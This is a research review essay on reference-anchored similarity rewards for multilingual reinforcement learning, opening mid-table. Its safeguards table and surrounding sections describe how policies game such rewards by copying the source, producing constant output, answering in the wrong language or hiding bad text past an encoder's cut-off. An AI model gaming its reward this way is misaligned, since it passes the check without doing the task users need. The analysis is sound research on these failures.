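| 2.7 | 7.4 | 1.36 |
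| 4.0 | 16.0 | 1.23 |
| 6.0 | 36.0 | 0.62 |
| 7.4 | 54.6 | 0.00 |

The proxy reward can keep rising throughout. At the peak, a typical output is about 1,600 times as probable under the policy as under the starting model. For a 200-token answer, this means each token is only about 4% more probable.

The slope of the curve is a − b − b log d, so the curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at d = e^(a/b), which is always about 2.7 times as far. The curve is fairly flat near the top, so stopping slightly late lowers the result only a little. A better scorer can also allow much more training before the peak. Lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 2.7 to 4.5 and raises its height from 1.36 to 1.79.

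A KL penalty doesn't remove the peak. In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments, it worked much like stopping early.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton fitted their formula to learned reward models, and it may not describe similarity rewards. Cosine similarity has a maximum of 1, which a policy can reach by reproducing the reference. If the reference is good and only good answers score near 1, quality might level off instead of falling back to zero. When the anchor is a source text, a copy of the source gets the perfect score, so quality seems much more likely to fall. The hotel review shows that a reference doesn't prevent a fall in quality when the metric gives high scores to bad text.

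None of the similarity experiments above fitted this curve. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues came closest, with a long run in which translation quality rose and then collapsed. But they tracked quality over training steps, not KL divergence, and nearly tied rewards may have caused the collapse. In *Echo-N1*, gaming began later when answers were compared with a reference, which suggests that a reference can postpone the peak. A direct test would be to train a policy on cosine similarity, save it at increasing KL divergences, and have people rate the answers from each version.

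### What the safeguards cost

Most teams responded to gaming by adding something to the reward or changing the scorer. These are the main failures, with the changes that helped and the problems they brought:

| Failure | Why it earns a high reward | Safeguard | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong language | The scorer ignores language or favours the anchor's | Give the lowest possible reward when a classifier rejects the language | If every output fails, GRPO has nothing to learn from |
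| Excess length | Extra content can raise relevance scores | Set a strict length limit | Su and colleagues' titles left out people and events |
| Copying | A text matches itself perfectly | Penalise overlap with the source | Qwen3-8B-Base began translating word for word |
| Constant output | A learned metric gives one text a high score against any reference | Add the SFT loss on the reference | The policy has less freedom to use its own wording |
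| Bad text after the cut-off | The encoder discards everything past its token limit | Use an encoder with a longer limit | One wrong sentence may affect the score less |

Under GRPO, a strict language check can weaken the training signal for quality. Suppose seven outputs pass, with rewards from 0.80 to 0.86 in steps of 0.01. On their own, their advantages would run from −1.5 to +1.5. If an eighth output fails the check and gets zero, its advantage is −2.64, and the other seven all get positive advantages, from 0.27 to 0.49. Even the worst of the seven becomes more likely. While language failures are common, the model therefore learns mostly about language and very little about quality. Liu and colleagues' penalty of −25 has the same effect, and once the penalty dominates the group, making it larger wouldn't help the model learn the language any faster.

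No such simple rule exists for a missing "not". Frias tried three repairs for the cosine check and tested them on two sets of rewritten instructions. Switching to the encoder that had done best in his audit failed on both sets. A formula that accounted for word overlap reached 75% accuracy on the first set but only 53% on the second, which was written separately (both averaged over changed and faithful rewrites). A model trained to detect contradictions was also close to chance on the second set. That set had only 40 rewrites, so a better contradiction detector might still work, but a team would have to test it on text from outside its own project.

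Cao had more success by giving extra weight to the parts of an embedding that best separate negations from paraphrases, but he recommends this only for tasks where negation matters and the ordinary embedding for the rest. A reward for general advice would need to handle both kinds of task. Another option is an LLM judge that checks for contradictions. In the Thai legal study, training with such a judge gave more consistent answers than training with similarity, at about two and a half times the cost.

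## What supervision is removed and what is still needed

Several of these safeguards bring back human input that the reward was supposed to make unnecessary. The SFT loss needs reference text, and a language check needs a classifier that somebody trained on labelled text. The rewards themselves also depend on more human input than they may appear to:

| Design | Does without | Still uses |
|---|---|---|
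| RLSR | Preference labels | 100,000 reference answers per dataset |
| BLEU reward | Preference labels | A pool of 50,000 reference answers, from which the team picks hard prompts |
| Thai legal answers | Preference labels, and an LLM judge during training | Reference answers and the correct citations |
| M2A, mathematics | Worked solutions in the language of the question | English solutions, a translator for the questions, a language identifier |
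| Tibetan reward | Preference labels | Tibetan references, translated pairs behind the encoder, 5,000 starter examples, a script check |
| MAPO | Preference labels, reference solutions, final answers | The same questions in several languages, translated pairs behind NLLB, earlier SFT in ten languages |
| Round trip | New translated pairs | English sentences, translated pairs behind NLLB |
| Thai titles | Thai references during reinforcement learning | 10,000 translated titles for SFT, a trained search model, a language check |

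None of these designs requires anyone to compare answers in the target language. But the Tibetan reward still uses about 95,000 Tibetan references, and many low-resource languages have far less translated text than that. MAPO needs less new material, largely because NLLB's developers had already collected translations for about 200 languages. For any other language, someone would have to collect them first.

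### Counting the labels

Suppose a team wants to train on 10,000 prompts in each of ten languages. If annotators compare one pair of answers per prompt in every language, they make 100,000 comparisons. With a cross-lingual reward, the team needs 10,000 reference answers in one language, plus a translator.

Writing an answer takes longer than comparing two. In *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2026) had five native speakers each compare 300 pairs of long Norwegian answers for fluency. Each speaker took 15 to 20 hours, or three to four minutes per pair. At that rate, 100,000 comparisons would take 5,000 to 6,700 hours. References would take less time if people could write each one in under half an hour, which seems realistic for most prompts. An eleventh language would add 10,000 comparisons but no new references.

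However, this count assumes that every language needs its own labels. If a reward model trained on English preferences also works in the other nine languages, 10,000 comparisons are enough. Those comparisons take 500 to 670 hours, so writing references would take longer unless each one took about four minutes or less.

### Preferences hidden in the references

A team can have a language model write the references instead of people, but it then usually relies indirectly on that model's preference training. Wang and colleagues describe RLSR's references as "human-labeled", although both of their datasets contain model-written material. In the part of TULU that Chang and colleagues used, models such as ChatGPT wrote more than half of the answers.

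*Infinity Instruct* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes how the other dataset, INFINITY, was built. Models rewrote instructions to make them harder and generated worked solutions to mathematics problems. GPT-4 also graded several open models' answers, and the instructions those models handled badly went into the next round of rewriting. GPT-4's judgements therefore influenced which prompts ended up in the data.

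OpenAI trained ChatGPT on human preferences, which affected its tone, formatting and what it refuses to do. A policy rewarded for resembling ChatGPT's answers can pick up these qualities without new preference labels, but it still relies indirectly on the labels OpenAI paid for.

The dataset had a large effect on RLSR's results. For all three models, SFT on INFINITY gave a higher length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval than RLSR on TULU with either encoder. For Qwen-32B, SFT on INFINITY reached 37.1%, while RLSR on TULU reached at most 20.1%. Perhaps INFINITY's answers are closer to what LLM judges rate highly, though the two datasets also differ in their prompts.

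Preferences can also come from the starting model. The Thai legal models and M2A began as instruction-tuned models, and Li and colleagues point out that most official instruction-tuned models have already had preference training. Even a base model may have picked up some chatbot habits. After training with BLEU, Qwen2.5-3B began 51.6% of its answers with "Certainly!", a phrase found in fewer than 1% of the references. Chang and colleagues suggest that GRPO amplified a tendency from Qwen's original training.

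LLM judges then reintroduce preferences during evaluation. They supplied the main measures of answer quality for RLSR, the BLEU reward and the Thai legal models. If one preference-trained model writes the references and another judges the results, a higher score may partly reflect the policy learning preferences that the two models share. Researchers could measure this by training one policy on TULU's human-written references and another on its model-written ones, then having people compare the two policies' answers.

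### What a single reference cannot express

Suppose the reference is "Take one tablet every six hours", and the policy writes "every eight hours" in one answer and "every hour" in another. Both are wrong, but the second could cause an overdose. The reference doesn't indicate which mistake is worse, and an encoder may give the two answers nearly the same score. A person comparing them would choose "every eight hours".

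A preference label doesn't directly record how serious an error is, either. In the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between two answers' scores depends on how consistently annotators choose one over the other. If 98% of them prefer the same answer, the gap is 3.9, whether the other answer contains a dangerous dose or an obvious typo. Ratings on a scale, or written criteria that give some errors more weight, record severity better.

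A model also learns little from references about when to refuse. If a user asks how to get into someone else's email account, the reference might be "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." When none of the policy's outputs refuses, GRPO reinforces the one closest to the reference, and that output might apologize and then give full instructions. The reference also doesn't show how to respond to someone locked out of their own account. A model can learn the difference from preference labels on many such requests, if the annotators are consistent. Chang and colleagues found that models trained with a reward model refused slightly more often than those trained with BLEU, but a refusal rate doesn't show whether a model refused the right requests.

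One solution is to give an LLM judge both the reference and written criteria. Samuel and colleagues told their judge that the reference might not be perfect or the only good approach. Their criteria also covered safety, and an answer could lose marks for giving harmful help or for being needlessly cautious. This method can capture much more than cosine similarity, but it relies on the judge's own preference training.

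Preferences that differ between cultures are harder to handle. The introduction to *Learn Globally, Speak Locally* lists the Chinese *guānxi* (roughly, personal connections), the Japanese *wa* (harmony) and the Korean *jeong* (affection or attachment) among concepts that are hard to translate faithfully. Suppose an English reference advises someone to turn down a colleague's request with a direct "no". A Japanese answer that recommends a gentler hint might be better advice in Japan but score lower. Separate references for each language would help, but the team would then have to write several sets instead of one.

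### The cost of borrowing from another language

Translated text often keeps traces of the original language, known as translationese, even when its grammar is correct. Samuel and colleagues give the example of the Norwegian phrase "gjøre en forskjell", a literal translation of "make a difference". They wanted to train a model to follow instructions in Norwegian without teaching it translationese.

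They started with NorMistral, an 11-billion-parameter model that had already learned from a large amount of Norwegian text. One pass of SFT on 1,000 English conversations taught it to respond to prompts. They then compared two ways of using a further set of English prompts with human-written answers:

- For SFT, they translated both the prompts and the answers into Norwegian and trained the model to reproduce the answers.
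- For reinforcement learning, they translated only the prompts. The model wrote eight Norwegian answers to each one, and an LLM judge, Mistral Nemo, scored them from 1 to 10 with the English answer as a guide.

The second method is a cross-lingual reference-anchored reward that uses a judge instead of an encoder. Native speakers preferred its fluency over SFT's in 67.5% of comparisons, counting each tie as half a win. About a third of the comparisons were ties, so it won roughly 51% and lost 16%. It also beat Mistral Nemo, the model used as its judge, in 91.8% of comparisons.

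A judge that writes poor Norwegian can therefore be used to train a model that writes it well. Samuel and colleagues tried eight judges, whose own fluency ranged from 39 to 84 on an automatic scale of 0 to 100, and the policies they trained all scored between 92 and 94. The scores come from a model built on NorMistral, so they may be biased towards NorMistral's style, but they matched the annotators' choice in 85.5% of the cases where the annotators had a clear preference.

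Even a small amount of translated text reduced fluency. The final score fell from 94.2 to 91.0 when the team translated the 1,000 starter conversations into Norwegian. SFT on the larger translated dataset scored 85.7 with the best translation model and 75.5 with a version of NLLB.

These results favour using an English reference to score answers over translating it for the model to imitate. But NorMistral already wrote fluent Norwegian, while a model that writes poor Swahili or Tibetan has no fluency to preserve. And unlike the judge, MAPO and the round trip reward answers for being easy to translate, so they may reward translationese directly.

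### When a naturalness reward favours the wrong variety

A reward for natural-sounding text also needs a source of information about what sounds natural. *Enhancing LLM Translation Performance for Spanish–Valencian through Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (Guerrero Castelló, 2026) tested this on Valencian, a variety of Catalan with some of its own words and verb forms. For example, "today" is usually "hui" in Valencian and "avui" in standard Catalan.

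After SFT on 50,000 sentence pairs from news articles, Guerrero Castelló continued training with GRPO and one of two rewards. The first combined chrF against a Valencian reference with a classifier that estimated whether a person had written the translation. The classifier had learned to separate human from machine translations in standard Catalan. The second reward combined chrF with COMET and a measure of word variety, and penalised exact copies of the source. The last column shows how often each model chose the Valencian form in 35 pairs of alternatives:

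| Training | chrF | Valencian forms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.0 | 3.2% |
| SFT | 83.2 | 41.0% |
| SFT, then GRPO with the naturalness classifier | 81.7 | 15.9% |
| SFT, then GRPO with COMET and word variety | 84.7 | 36.2% |

The naturalness reward removed more than half of the Valencian forms that the model had learned from SFT. Use of "hui" fell from 71% to zero. Guerrero Castelló attributes this to the classifier giving Valencian forms lower scores because it had been trained only on standard Catalan. This is plausible, and scoring pairs of sentences that differ only in these forms would test it directly. The run with the classifier used half as many sentences as the other run, but less training doesn't explain why it lost more of the dialect.

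The overall chrF score fell by only 1.5 points because many of the alternatives differ by just a few letters. A cross-lingual encoder might also miss the change, and a language check that labels both varieties as Catalan would miss it.

### Transferring preferences instead of references

The main alternative to these rewards is to use English preference labels for every language. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) tested this in *CROCO* with 20,000 English prompts translated into Danish, Dutch, French, German, Italian and Spanish.

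For each prompt, CroCo has the policy write 64 answers. A reward model scores them directly, without translation. It was trained only on English preference labels, but it was built from a multilingual language model. The highest-scoring answer becomes the preferred one in a DPO pair. The rejected answer is the one whose score is closest to two standard deviations below the mean. If the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 3, CroCo picks the answer closest to 4. In earlier English experiments, this worked better than using the lowest-scoring answer.

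The method relies on the reward model ranking answers correctly within each language. If the model scores every Danish answer five points too low, their ranking stays the same. But when CroCo trains on all the languages together, a pair can apparently contain answers in two languages, and the offset could then change which one ranks higher.

The team trained two models that already followed instructions, EuroLLM-9B and aya-3B. EuroEval tests skills such as reading comprehension, knowledge and judging whether sentences are grammatical. These are the average changes in score over the seven languages, calculated from the paper's results for joint training:

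| Training | EuroLLM-9B | aya-3B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the dataset's answers, translated where needed | −6.3 | −7.5 |
| SFT on the model's own highest-scoring answers | 0.0 | −7.4 |
| CroCo | +0.4 | +0.1 |

CroCo clearly damaged the models less than SFT did, but it hardly improved their scores on these tests. The paper's text reports gains for aya-3B in 11 of 14 settings, while its table shows only seven. The SFT learning rate was 40 times CroCo's, so a lower rate might have caused less forgetting.

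The results on open-ended prompts are better. With a Qwen model as the judge, EuroLLM's length-controlled win rate against its untrained version ranged from 53.8% in Danish to 58.4% in Dutch, and aya-3B's ranged from 55.5% to 66.3%. With Magistral as the judge, EuroLLM's win rate ranged from 51.1% to 56.9%, and aya-3B's was slightly below 50% in Danish and English. The reward model is also built on Qwen, so the first judge may share some of its preferences. No people compared the answers.

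EuroLLM also improved in Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh when the team trained it on each separately. This is encouraging for languages with few resources, but all four use the Latin alphabet and have some support in existing models, so the experiments don't show whether the method would work for Tibetan.

Zhang and colleagues also report that CroCo outperforms MAPO, but they compared it with an already trained 13-billion-parameter MAPO model instead of applying MAPO to EuroLLM or aya-3B. MAPO's experiments used mathematics for training, which isn't among the skills listed for EuroEval. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of which training method is better.

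CroCo may not need translated prompts. Training EuroLLM separately for each of the six other languages raised EuroEval scores by an average of 0.9 points with translated prompts and 0.4 with English prompts. The difference comes entirely from Italian. Across the other five languages, English prompts did slightly better, with an average gain of 0.6 points against 0.3.

If English preferences transfer this well, reference-anchored rewards are not the only way to avoid collecting labels in each language. References can still supply information that a reward model may lack, such as the correct answer to a question about Thai tax law, but preference labels better show which of two mistakes is worse. Both approaches need a model that can read the target language, and English labels reflect English speakers' preferences just as English references do.

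CroCo's data would allow a direct comparison, because its prompts come from an SFT dataset and already have English answers. A team could rank the same 64 outputs once with the reward model and once by cosine similarity to the English answer, train a policy on each ranking, and ask native speakers which policy gives better answers.
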